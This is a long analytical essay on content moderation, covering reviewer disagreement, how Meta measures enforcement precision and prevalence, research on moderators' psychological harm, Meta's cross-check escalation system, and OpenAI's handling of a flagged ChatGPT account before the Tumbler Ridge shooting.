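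*ToxiREX* describes how its annotators reviewed their own disagreements. They compared their descriptions of what 47 English comments implied, using only comments whose toxicity they had already agreed on. Depending on the question, they had given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments. After they corrected slips and counted different but compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. In most of the remaining cases, each annotator thought the others' reading was reasonable. They couldn't reconcile their readings in at most 9% of cases. So a lot of the apparent disagreement came from carelessness or wording. However, the exercise left out every comment whose toxicity was in dispute, and those are the ones a moderator would most want to understand.

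Giving reviewers more context does not reliably reduce disagreement. When Suvarna and colleagues added a comment before and after some posts, the gap between group members and outsiders narrowed for posts about Asian and Black people but widened for the other six groups. Chen and Zhang also had mixed results when they added context to every comment. In a simulation, they added context only to ambiguous comments and had reviewers deliberate only on disputed ones. This reduced both kinds of uncertainty among the comments that got either treatment, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant when they included the comments that needed neither.

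Written rules help reviewers agree. In the Arabic study, they raised agreement from 0.37 to 0.52. The annotators agreed more about what Facebook's standards said, but presumably still disagreed about what Facebook ought to allow. Platforms measure only the first kind of agreement. If a policy team rules that a certain phrase is always a violation, reviewers will agree on nearly every post containing it, even if half of them think the ruling is unjust.

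A platform can find out why its reviewers disagree by trying simple remedies one at a time. It can first ask the same reviewers again without showing them their earlier answers, which catches slips. It can then show them the whole post and the surrounding conversation, and after that have the policy team explain how the rule applies. Finally, it can ask the reviewers what they think the rule should be, and keep those answers separate from the enforcement decision. A disagreement that appears only at this last step is about values. Doing this for every post would be far too expensive, but a few hundred disputed posts from each queue would show what kinds of disagreement occur there.

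Recording which rule each reviewer relied on would also help. Meta doesn't require its moderators to give reasons. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two AI models the same complete policy and asked them to cite the passages behind their decisions. The models cited similar passages when they reached the same verdict and very different ones when they disagreed. If human reviewers behave the same way, some disagreements that seem to be about a post are really about which part of the policy applies to it, and the policy team can fix those.

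### How Meta measures its mistakes

Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of the posts it has acted on. *Meta's Precision* (2025) reports that these labellers wrongly mark some posts as violations and miss real violations in others. Two people may therefore label the same post, with a third breaking the tie if they disagree. This majority vote corrects independent mistakes well, but it often misses mistakes that the labellers share.

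Precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and averaged around 91% and 92% by the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative site The Post Millennial, gives Meta's totals for the 2025 quarter as upwards of 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together that is about 570,000 a day, not counting any violations that Meta missed.

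Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company measures precision separately for each kind of harm, applies it to the number of removals of that kind, and adds up the results, rather than using one precision figure for all removals. It does this because Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 5 million violent posts with 60% precision. Overall precision is then 91.5%, and applying that to the violent posts would suggest about 430,000 wrongful removals when there were 2 million.

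By the same arithmetic, the headline figure is a poor guide to accuracy on contested speech. In this example, two in five removals for violence are wrong, but these errors barely change the overall figure. Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* presents removals, precision and wrongful removals as totals across policies, but a reader who cares about slurs or political threats needs them broken down by policy. The count of wrongful removals also rises whenever Meta removes more, even if it is no less careful. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the count for what Meta called "a very brief period".

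If labellers independently misjudged 10% of posts, measured precision could never exceed 90%, even if every removal was correct, because they would reject a tenth of them. Meta's results of 91% and 92% therefore imply that its labels are more consistent than that. Errors that labellers share with the original reviewers raise measured precision instead. A labeller who sees the same single image, knows the same list of slurs and has had the same training as the original reviewer will tend to confirm the reviewer's mistakes, and the platform will record them as correct removals.

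### When the labels define the truth

This makes the measurement circular. Reviewers decide what comes down, and other people trained in the same rules decide whether they were right. Their decisions also train and test the classifiers. If everyone reads an exception too narrowly, all of these checks will still show good results. If one of Meta's samples had included the Argentine poem, a labeller who reasoned like the two reviewers would have counted their decision toward the 90%. Meta recognised the mistake only when its policy experts looked at all eight images, and their view is also a human judgment, though made with more information and authority.

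Comparisons between people and machines raise the same question. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports Meta's claim that its language models make 13% fewer errors than its human reviewers. The meaning of that figure depends on whose labels define an error.

Outside auditing still relies on the company's own criteria. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), an auditor concluded that the company's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated, based on criteria Meta had specified. The auditor added that a different but acceptable technique "can result in materially different measurements". An audit like this can catch miscounting, but it doesn't assess whether "Gays are not normal" should count as a violation.

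Meta estimates prevalence by having people label a sample of content views, so a change in reviewer training can change the estimate. On Instagram, measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.09–0.11% in the fourth. Meta wrote that it "appeared to increase" and again attributed this to improvements in reviewer training and workflows, so there may have been no more nudity on Instagram than before.

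Because violations are so rare, a small change in labelling can produce a shift like this. If retrained reviewers labelled an extra 35 views in every 100,000 as nudity, the reported rate would rise by about half, from the middle of the earlier range to the middle of the later one. Meta considers the new training better. If it is, Instagram had been showing people more nudity than Meta reported.

A shift in labelling can also change measured precision. If labellers become more likely to call an image nudity, they will find more violations in a sample of views, which raises measured prevalence, and approve more of the removals they check, which raises measured precision. Instagram's precision rose by about five points between the third quarter of 2025 and the middle of 2026, and the retraining happened in between. Meta may well have become more careful over those months, but we can't tell from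 the published figures how much of the rise came from that and how much from a change in the labellers.

A platform can fix this with little extra work by having its retrained reviewers relabel part of the previous quarter's sample, then publishing the old and new figures side by side. If Instagram's retrained reviewers had relabelled the third-quarter sample and found about 0.10%, that would have shown that only the labelling had changed. The relabelled sample should include many borderline posts, because a random thousand views would contain only about one violation.

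Meta has since had another reason to do this. In March 2026 it said its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to help measure prevalence. In the report that followed, the measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but if Meta also changed how it labelled the sample, some of the fall could again come from the labels.

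## Limiting the psychological harm to reviewers

Somebody has to look at images of torture or child abuse for a platform to remove them. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists repeated exposure to such material on a screen as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) if the exposure is part of a person's job. People with PTSD have intrusive memories, avoid reminders of what they saw and are often on edge. Surveys keep finding high rates of distress among moderators, but it is much harder to say how much of that distress the work causes and which parts of the work cause it.

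### Surveys, interviews and diagnoses

Much of the published evidence comes from Ruth Spence and her colleagues at Middlesex University. For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, they recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to share the survey. Of the 213 who started it, 167 finished. About 35% reported moderate to severe distress on the CORE-10, a ten-question scale that covers anxiety, depression and trauma over the past week.

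An open survey like this may attract people the job has hurt. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced that problem by surveying a single company in the entertainment industry, where 160 of roughly 200 moderators took part. This time 24% reported moderate to severe distress, compared with 17% of students in an earlier study.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used both questionnaires and clinical interviews to assess moderators. The first survey covered 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD and 49% above the one for depression. The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 48%, but that covers only the 90 people who had experienced a qualifying trauma. In a second sample of 19 American moderators, five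 scored above the PTSD cutoff, but trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 26%. Still, the gap is a good reason to treat questionnaire scores as measures of symptoms rather than as diagnoses.

The interviewers also assessed 26 data labellers and technical support workers with similar pay and education. They diagnosed a current mood disorder in three of the 19 moderators and none of the comparison group. Eleven of the moderators had a history of major depression, compared with seven of the comparison group. Nobody had assessed the moderators before they started, so it is unclear whether the job makes people depressed or people with a history of depression are more likely to take it.

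The study's most striking result, a very large difference in interviewer-rated PTSD severity, is less informative than it looks. Interviewers rated symptoms only for people who had experienced a qualifying trauma. Viewing disturbing content at work could qualify, so all 19 moderators were rated, while 25 of the 26 comparison workers apparently scored zero automatically.

It isn't clear how much the amount of exposure matters. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The latter scored almost the same as people who saw it even less often, so the harm may come mainly from having no days without it. But moderators estimated their own exposure, and someone who is already distressed may find more posts distressing. Gauthier and colleagues asked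 about hours per day instead and found no reliable link with PTSD or depression. Their participants typically spent about four hours a day or less on disturbing content, perhaps because employers cap it, so the study couldn't show the effect of eight hours.

Support at work may matter too. In the 167-person survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for whether moderators had supportive colleagues, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. Gauthier and colleagues found more depression among people who thought their workplace neglected wellness. But depressed people may judge their colleagues and employers more harshly. When the American participants answered again three months later, their earlier workplace ratings didn't predict their symptoms.

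Interviews give a better idea of what the symptoms are like. For *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 people who had reviewed child sexual abuse material. Some had intrusive images of it during sex with their partners. A couple avoided children, especially children who might get upset. Many coped by shutting down emotionally, and one tried to think of the material as a TV series. A few then worried about what their numbness revealed about them. Managers made things better or worse depending on whether they understood the work, and several moderators complained of managers who cared only about quotas.

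Moderators may not be free to describe any of this, because many employers require non-disclosure agreements. Companies also keep their own research private, partly because evidence of harm could help people who sue them. The employer in Spence and DeMarco's study didn't want its data shared. Studies of current staff miss everyone who has already quit, possibly including those the work affected most.

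### What the courts have decided

In Scola v. Facebook, American moderators accused the company of failing to protect them from psychological injury. Facebook settled in 2020, so no court ruled on whether the work had made them ill. A California judge approved the settlement in 2021. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) gives the amount as $52 million, while the news site Bizcommunity gives $85 million, which may include other parts of the agreement. The settlement covered more than 10,000 moderators, so $52 million comes to less than $5,200 each on average.

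In 2024, a Spanish court ruled that a Facebook moderator's mental illness was work-related. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), a report by doctors at a Barcelona hospital, describes a moderator with PTSD. Cases like these support the claim that moderation can make somebody seriously ill, but they can't show how often it does.

The largest dispute is in Kenya, where Meta's contractor Sama employed moderators in Nairobi. Daniel Motaung, who says the work gave him PTSD, brought the first suit. About 185 others brought a second after losing their jobs in 2023. In the two cases, the moderators accuse Meta and its partners of human trafficking, unfair dismissal, union busting and poor working conditions, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The plaintiffs in the second suit want $1.6 billion, according to TechCabal's *Meta's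 ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* (2024).

Some of the moderators told the Associated Press that they watched horrific content for eight hours a day, for $414 a month, and that Sama did little to provide professional counselling. Doctors have reportedly diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD or related conditions. The moderators' court filings, described in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, link those conditions to the work. The diagnoses provide far more clinical evidence than the academic studies have, but they come from people who joined a lawsuit, so they don't show how common these conditions are among moderators in general.

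Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices. Meta also argued that Kenyan courts couldn't try it because it isn't registered there, according to a timeline kept by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The labour court rejected that argument in February 2023, as did the Court of Appeal in September 2024. DW's *Kenya* (2023) reports that settlement talks collapsed in October 2023 after the moderators turned down an offer they considered too low.

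In February 2026 a judge postponed rulings in both cases. In April the labour court ruled for the group of moderators, according to a summary in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). The summary does not make clear whether the court upheld their claims or only allowed the case to continue, so the ruling is not yet good evidence that the work caused their illnesses.

### Blurring and greyscale

Meta lets its moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. In a 2019 trial by Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan, 76 working moderators spent two weeks with ordinary images and then two weeks with greyscale ones, and their positive mood improved. Another 37 switched to blurred images, which they found frustrating, and their positive mood got worse. Neither change affected negative mood. Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *HateBuffer* that the moderators' performance held up. But the trial had no comparison group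 that kept using ordinary images, and the moderators may have expected greyscale to help.

For *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) ran more carefully controlled experiments, though with online workers, few of whom had ever been moderators. They randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, in the original, greyscale or blurred form. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. The number of intrusive memories over the next five minutes was also no lower with blurring or greyscale.

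In a second experiment, 365 people chose a format. About 70% chose the original images, mostly because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose blurring or greyscale did no better and found their intrusive memories more distressing, possibly because more sensitive people had chosen those formats. They still tended to believe that the format had helped, so moderators' praise for such a tool is weak evidence that it works.

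Accuracy was about the same in every group, at roughly 13.5 out of 14 clear violations. However, the researchers excluded anyone who got more than three of those wrong, which could hide a serious loss of accuracy. A missing detail is also least likely to matter when the violation is clear. A blurred image might be much harder to judge if the decision depended on a small symbol or somebody's age. The researchers didn't report how the formats affected speed.

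Letting people control how much each image is blurred may work better. In a 2020 experiment by Das, Dang and Lease, mock moderators who could adjust the blur with a slider were in a better mood afterwards than people who saw unblurred images. A fixed blur had no such benefit. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, say that moderators in these earlier trials remained efficient. Lee and colleagues also describe a video trial in which blurring and greyscale preserved accuracy, and people thought a cartoon filter effectively reduced negative emotions.

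Purely mental techniques have done worse. Guides for journalists recommend imagining bulletproof glass between yourself and the screen. McDonough and colleagues had 100 online workers do this while judging graphic images, and 102 others judge the same images without the technique. Imagining the glass made no difference to mood, anxiety or intrusive memories. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) showed moderators pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks, and this didn't reliably help either. The participants had been judging sexist, racist and threatening text, and those who had moderated for longest felt worst.

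### Counselling, limits and choice

Counselling is hard to evaluate because people tend to seek it when they are already struggling. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used the wellbeing service were no less distressed than those who didn't, though they had somewhat fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. About 61% of moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it improved their mental health. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed.

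Some moderators struggle to pay for psychological care or avoid it. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a review of research on this kind of work, describes a contractor who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. Others avoided counsellors because they were afraid of traumatising the counsellors.

Contractors also train moderators to cope. TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, followed 311 of its moderators while they took part in paid sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system. Savio and colleagues, who all work for TaskUs, found that the average secondary trauma score barely changed. It was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 about a year later, on a scale from 10 to 50. The average burnout score rose by about a point.

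Only 131 of the 311 had results at the last stage, because the others had left, joined too late or not answered. Those 131 had started with an average secondary trauma score of 20.2, while the other 180 averaged about 21.8. The overall average therefore stayed flat partly because the people missing from the last stage had started with higher scores. The 131 got slightly worse, though not by a statistically significant amount. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits, which makes its staff an unusual group. The study had no control group because the researchers thought it would be unethical to deny anyone the training. TaskUs could have trained some teams a few months before others, which would have provided a comparison without permanently denying anyone the training.

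Platforms can also limit how long a reviewer spends on disturbing material each day, or rotate people between queues. No published trial seems to have tested either measure with moderators. The survey evidence on daily exposure gives some reason to try whole days away from such material as well as shorter shifts. Rotation will probably lead to more mistakes at first, because reviewers have to learn the rules of an unfamiliar queue.

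Giving reviewers some control over their queue could help those with particular sensitivities. One of the moderators Spence and Bifulco interviewed could not bear content about bestiality because she had a dog, but had to review it anyway. An opt-out would have spared her with little disruption. But if many reviewers opt out of the same material, the rest see more of it. Opt-outs from contested topics would also change whose judgment counts. If everyone who thinks a rule is unjust avoids enforcing it, the remaining reviewers will agree with each other more, and the platform may take that as a sign that the rule is clear.

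### What is left when software takes the easy posts

Automation can make each reviewer's work more disturbing even if the total amount of disturbing material stays the same. Suppose a queue of 1,000 posts contains 800 easy ones, 100 graphic ones and 100 that are contested but not graphic. Each reviewer handles 500 posts a day. Software takes over 700 of the easy posts and later 80 of the graphic ones. Each time, the platform cuts staff so that the remaining reviewers handle as many posts a day as before.

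| What the software handles | Posts left for people | Graphic posts per reviewer per day | Contested posts per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 700 easy posts | 300 | 167 | 167 |
| 700 easy and 80 graphic posts | 220 | 45 | 227 |

In the second row, people still review 100 graphic posts, but fewer reviewers share them. If the platform kept all its reviewers and let them slow down, each would still see 50 a day. The number of graphic posts each reviewer sees therefore depends on staffing as well as on the software. In the third row, exposure to graphic posts falls below its original level, and contested decisions make up nearly half of the work.

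There is little direct evidence of this effect. The closest parallel comes from police work. In *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, officers described managing their workload by sending other kinds of cases to contractors, which left the officers working on child abuse cases more of the time. The officers found a mixture of cases less draining.

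Reddit moderators have had a better experience. *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024) summarises interviews with 16 of them, which suggested that AutoModerator took over menial tasks and protected them from some emotional labour, but also created new problems. AutoModerator can remove abuse before a person sees it, so it may reduce unpleasant work as well as easy work. At TaskUs, even teams assigned to the worst material saw harmless and ambiguous posts. To measure the effect properly, a platform would have to track what each reviewer sees and how they are doing, both before and after it automates part of a queue.

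### Strain from the decisions themselves

A system that passed only hard value judgments to people might show them no graphic material at all. This would protect reviewers from some of the harm described so far, but perhaps not all of it. People can suffer what psychologists call moral injury when they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who handle harmful content for AI companies' safety work, compares them to soldiers and health workers, who can suffer moral injury after making decisions that conflict with their beliefs.

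Moderators sometimes have to enforce rules they disagree with. Spence and Bifulco cite research in which volunteer moderators felt guilty about doing so, and another study in which volunteers whose values didn't match their community's were more likely to quit. Facebook put paid reviewers in a similar position when it told them to treat people of unclear age as adults, since some thought this would leave abused children without help.

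Some evidence also suggests that this strain is milder than the harm from graphic content. One of Spence and Bifulco's interviewees had seen less turnover among people who reviewed bullying, election misinformation and adult nudity than among those who reviewed more traumatic material. That is one person's impression, and people may stay in jobs that harm them. In Spence and DeMarco's study, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved, so moderation isn't necessarily worse than other demanding work.

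Material without gore can still do harm. Spence and Bifulco quote a hate speech moderator from an earlier study who found herself checking white men's tattoos for hate symbols when she was out. Her distress came from what she had read, and it isn't clear that having to decide what to do about it contributed. The same is true of any distress caused by the sexist and racist posts that Cook, Cai and Wohn used.

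None of these studies separates the effect of disturbing content from the effect of making difficult decisions. Gauthier and colleagues compared moderators with technology workers who didn't expect to see disturbing content and didn't moderate, so the groups differed in both respects. A better test would compare moderators on two non-graphic queues with the same pay, pace and support, one full of clear spam and the other full of disputed political speech or reclaimed slurs. If the second group became more distressed over several months, the difficulty of the decisions would be a plausible cause.

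Blurring can't help a reviewer who understands a post and thinks the rule is wrong. Being able to escalate the post to someone who can make an exception might help, but that person then has to make the decision, along with many others like it.

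## Sending hard cases to specialists and executives

Some posts need a rule that only specialist teams may apply. At Meta, these escalation-only rules include the newsworthiness allowance and the "spirit of the policy" exception, which lets specialists leave up a post that breaks a rule's wording but not its purpose.

Some bans are escalation-only too. In 2022, Facebook's violence policy prohibited violent threats against law enforcement officials, but only teams able to consider extra context could decide whether a post broke that rule. Meta marked such rules in its public standards with a yellow exclamation point. A police officer who wanted a threat taken down could therefore need the case escalated, just as a newspaper that wanted an exception could.

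### Why platforms limit discretion

In its reply to the Oversight Board's recommendations on cross-check, Meta said it hadn't let larger groups of reviewers make context-specific decisions because "quality and consistency of review suffers". It gave no figures, but the explanation is plausible. Whether a post is newsworthy depends on who posted it, what is happening in their country and what harm it might do, and a reviewer with one image and 50 seconds can't find out most of that. The newsworthiness allowance also gives little guidance, since almost anything a politician posts is of some public interest. If thousands of reviewers could grant it, similar posts would get different results, and users might learn which excuses worked.

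The drawback is that someone without discretion has to notice which posts need it. Neither of the reviewers who saw part of the Argentine poem noticed. Cross-check also sent only about 0.01% of marked content, or 10,000 posts a day, to reviewers with full discretion. If only one marked post in 1,000 deserved an exception, that would be 100,000 posts a day, and nine in ten of them would never reach those reviewers through cross-check, even if Meta chose perfectly which ones to send.

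Meta had repeatedly said that the same policies apply to all users. The Oversight Board called this misleading, because most people's posts never reach a reviewer authorized to apply all the policies.

### Two routes through cross-check

Cross-check delays enforcement on some posts so that people can look at them again. The Board learned about it in 2021 while considering Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, and only because it asked whether his account had received special treatment. Later that year, the Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee, and Meta asked the Board for advice. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions. The Board's 2022 opinion describes the program as it worked then.

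One route, Early Response Secondary Review, was for accounts on Meta's lists, including those of governments, news organisations, businesses, celebrities, and users whose posts Meta had often removed by mistake. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake with an account. Its "extremely high severity" tag was for accounts whose complaints might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer.

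A post from a listed account could go through five reviews. Software or a reviewer first marked it as a violation. A regional team of employees and contractors, who knew the market and its languages, then checked it. If they agreed, the post went to the Early Response Team, which could apply escalation-only rules and was the first group that could remove the post. That team could review an extreme or risky case again with policy experts and staff from the local public policy, communications and legal teams. Meta's global leadership was the last stage. The Early Response Team occasionally sent a case straight to the leadership, for example when time was short or a government might block Meta's services.

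If anyone at any stage decided the post broke no rule, the process ended and the post stayed up. Suppose each reviewer is independently wrong 10% of the time. A harmless post marked by software will come down only if the regional team and the Early Response Team are both wrong, which happens 1% of the time. A real violation will stay up if either team wrongly clears it, which happens 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). If the post goes through all four later reviews, a real violation will stay up 34% of the time. A majority vote among three such reviewers would make either mistake 2.8% of the time. The extra reviews on this route therefore reduced wrongful removals mostly by letting more violations stay up.

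The Early Response Team also had no language or regional expertise, so it relied on translations and background from the regional team. People who could read a post in Urdu or Arabic had no power to grant it an exception, so the decision often fell to people who couldn't read it.

The other route, General Secondary Review, could cover any user's posts. A program called the cross-check ranker scored marked posts on the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty, the chance of a mistake, the likely audience and the sensitivity of the account. High-scoring posts went into a queue for the regional teams. Those teams had to review posts from listed accounts first, so they reviewed the others only when they had time. Meta sent some of these other posts to outside contractors, and few reached the Early Response Team.

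| | Listed accounts | Posts the ranker selected |
|---|---|---|
| Another human review before any penalty | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers had time |
| Review by people with full discretion | Guaranteed before removal | Rare |
| If nobody reviewed the post | It stayed up | Meta applied the original penalty after two to four days |
| Share of marked posts that reviewers cleared | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 80% in February 2022, and 70% from March to May |

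### What happened when nobody looked

Reviewers found that most of the selected posts they checked were allowed, so Meta was probably penalising many harmless posts that were not reviewed before the deadline. Suppose the ranker selects 1,000 posts, 700 of them harmless, and reviewers get to 600 in time. If the remaining 400 contain the same mixture, Meta wrongly penalises 280 and correctly penalises 120. The share of harmless posts among those 400 may be lower, because the ranker prioritises posts that look like mistakes.

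Whether Meta should have left all 400 up instead depends on how bad one considers a missed violation compared with a wrongful removal. Removal is the better default only if a missed violation is more than 2.3 times as bad. If it is four times as bad, leaving all 400 up does more harm than removing them, at 480 units against 280. Leaving them up does less than half as much harm as removal, at 120 units against 280, if the two mistakes are equally bad.

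Meta had the opposite default for listed accounts, leaving their posts up while the posts waited for review. It was in effect weighing wrongful removals and missed violations in opposite ways, depending on who had posted. In some periods, reviewers cleared only 30% of the posts they checked from listed accounts, and the other 70% were violations. Leaving posts up during the wait then made sense only if a wrongful removal was more than 2.3 times as bad as a missed violation.

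The Board suggested using past overturn rates to decide what to do with a post while it awaits review. Meta refused to let such data influence new decisions because this could create a presumption that a post broke the rules before anyone had reviewed it. That worry is reasonable when judging an individual post, but any default involves some presumption, and Meta's defaults already favoured listed accounts.

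### Days of waiting

Meta wanted regional teams to review listed accounts' posts within 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. On average, a final decision took more than five days overall, about 12 days in the United States, and 17 in Afghanistan and Syria. One post spent 222 days in the queue.

The true average was probably well above five days, unless these figures cover different periods. About 42% of the content on this route came from the United States or Canada. If all of that content waited 12 days, the overall average would be five days even if every other post were decided instantly.

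Meta told the Board that content gets most of its views soon after it is posted. Removing a post after 12 days therefore prevents few views, and for a popular account, it may be little different from an exemption.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that the Brazilian footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person on Facebook and Instagram without that person's consent. According to press reports cited by the Oversight Board, the video stayed up for more than a day and got 56 million views. Meta blamed a backlog. The Board couldn't understand why such a post, from an account with more than 100 million followers, had not gone to the front of the queue.

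A faster review would have helped only partly. If the views came in evenly, a decision within 12 hours would still have allowed more than 20 million of them. Hiding the video immediately would have prevented nearly all the views, and Meta could still have reviewed it as many times as it liked. The Board recommended removing or hiding the most serious violations while they await review. This does little harm to the user if the post turns out to be allowed, unless its value depends on timing, as with breaking news.

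Meta told the Board that it would normally have disabled Neymar's account, but that it had only removed the content. It later announced a deal for him to stream games exclusively on Facebook Gaming. The Board doesn't show any connection between the leniency and the deal, but the people running the lists were protecting relationships of this kind.

### Who got the extra reviews

Most of the failures occurred because Meta promised to review more posts than its staff could handle. Meta said it had never meant to have a permanent backlog and that it considered the waiting posts low in severity. But it kept adding accounts and posts to the program. Users on the lists were largely protected from the shortage of reviewers because their posts stayed up while awaiting review, but other users lost the chance to have their posts reviewed.

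North Americans made up 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the content reviewed on the listed route. Meta earned about three times as much per user in North America as in Europe, and about 12 times as much as in Asia-Pacific. The Board thought these financial incentives shaped the program.

Meta had a team to enrol every eligible government official in cross-check. It had no comparable system for finding journalists and human rights defenders, and left that to employees who knew each country's market. Yet a reporter who quotes a banned group, or an activist who reposts a slur to condemn it, is especially likely to need an exception. Meta used people like these to explain why cross-check existed, but the Board concluded that the program seemed to serve business concerns more directly.

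A smaller set of users got automatic exemptions, which Meta called technical corrections. Each one blocked enforcement of a particular rule against a particular account, and Meta was applying about 1,000 a day. Meta's example was reputable publishers whose frequent posting its software flagged as spam. Such an exemption saves reviewers from correcting the same mistake every day. In the past, though, different teams had granted exemptions without coordinating, and some accounts had accidentally become immune to many kinds of enforcement.

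### Did escalation make decisions better?

Meta measured cross-check by its overturn rate and wanted that rate to be high. A high rate could mean that specialists were correcting a lot of mistakes or that they were lenient with powerful users. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, or whether employees made better decisions than contractors.

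This is a serious gap in the evidence for escalation in general. People with more time, context and authority seem likely to decide better, and in the Argentine case they did by the Board's standards. But the higher levels at Meta also heard from the public policy and communications teams, who have reasons to care how a politician or an advertiser will react, so escalating a post can bring more pressure about its author along with more context.

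A platform could test for this by having a separate group of specialists judge a sample of the posts without knowing who wrote them. They would need to know something about the author, since a slur can mean different things from different people, but a description such as "a national politician" or "a member of the targeted group" might be enough. If the separate group removed many more of the listed accounts' posts than the original teams had, status would be a likely explanation. Running the same test on ordinary users' posts would show how often specialists disagree for other reasons.

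### Meta's defence and its changes

Meta's main defence was that wrongly removing a prominent post does unusual damage, because it deprives the many people who want to hear from their leaders or from journalists in a war zone. Meta also told the Board that preventing such mistakes was generally more important to it than limiting views of violations, "due to the perception of censorship". The Board took this to mean that Meta might be putting its reputation ahead of people's rights. Concern for reputation and concern for rights can favour the same decision, so it is hard to tell from any one case which mattered.

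Meta said it would implement 11 of the Board's 32 numbered recommendations fully and 15 partly. It rejected five and was still considering one. It agreed to eliminate the backlog for listed accounts. It also agreed, where possible, to separate accounts it protects for business reasons from those it protects on human rights grounds, and to use reviewers who speak the relevant language. It said it already removed some extremely severe content during the wait. In busy periods, it would consider applying the earlier reviewer's decision to listed accounts' posts that had waited too long, as it did for other users' posts.

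Meta refused to label protected accounts publicly, arguing that this would make them targets and encourage abuse of the system. It also refused to let people apply for protection. The Board wanted the human rights reviews to be free of business considerations and run by a team that did not report to public policy staff. Meta replied that business considerations would always be part of its operations. It said the public policy team was one of many it consulted and that no single team determined the outcome.

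Meta would only "explore" letting more reviewers make context-specific decisions, and only where it could first show that they would be consistent. The condition is sensible, but consistency is an odd test for exceptions, because reviewers could meet it by never granting any.

In April 2024 Meta renamed the listed route Secondary Sensitive Entity Review. Outsiders can't easily judge how much else improved. Meta promised an annual report on cross-check but didn't commit to particular figures. It also declined to publish how many views violating posts received while awaiting review, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether another case like Neymar's had become less likely.

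In its reply, Meta also disclosed a separate system it was already using, Dynamic Multi Review, in which several people review the same post before Meta makes a final decision. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how many people have seen the post, how fast it is spreading and how much harm it might do. Because the factors Meta lists concern the post and its audience, an unknown person's post can qualify as easily as a celebrity's. But Meta doesn't suggest that these reviewers can apply escalation-only rules. Extra reviews can correct mistakes that reviewers make independently, but they won't help if a post needs an exception that none of the reviewers can grant.

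### When a chatbot user describes violence

AI companies have begun to escalate conversations in a similar way. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, described how the company sent the conversations of ChatGPT users who seemed to be planning to harm others to a small team trained in its usage policies and authorized to ban accounts. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might tell the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

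Other users can't see these conversations to report them, so a person at OpenAI is unlikely to read one unless software flags it. The reviewers also have to predict what someone will do, which is harder than deciding whether a post contains a slur. That prediction is a factual question, but how likely an attack must be before a company reports a private conversation to the police is a value judgment.

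In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm (Mother Jones, 2026). OpenAI banned the account and didn't contact the police.

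On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the victims were her mother, her 11-year-old half-brother, five students and a teacher's aide. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

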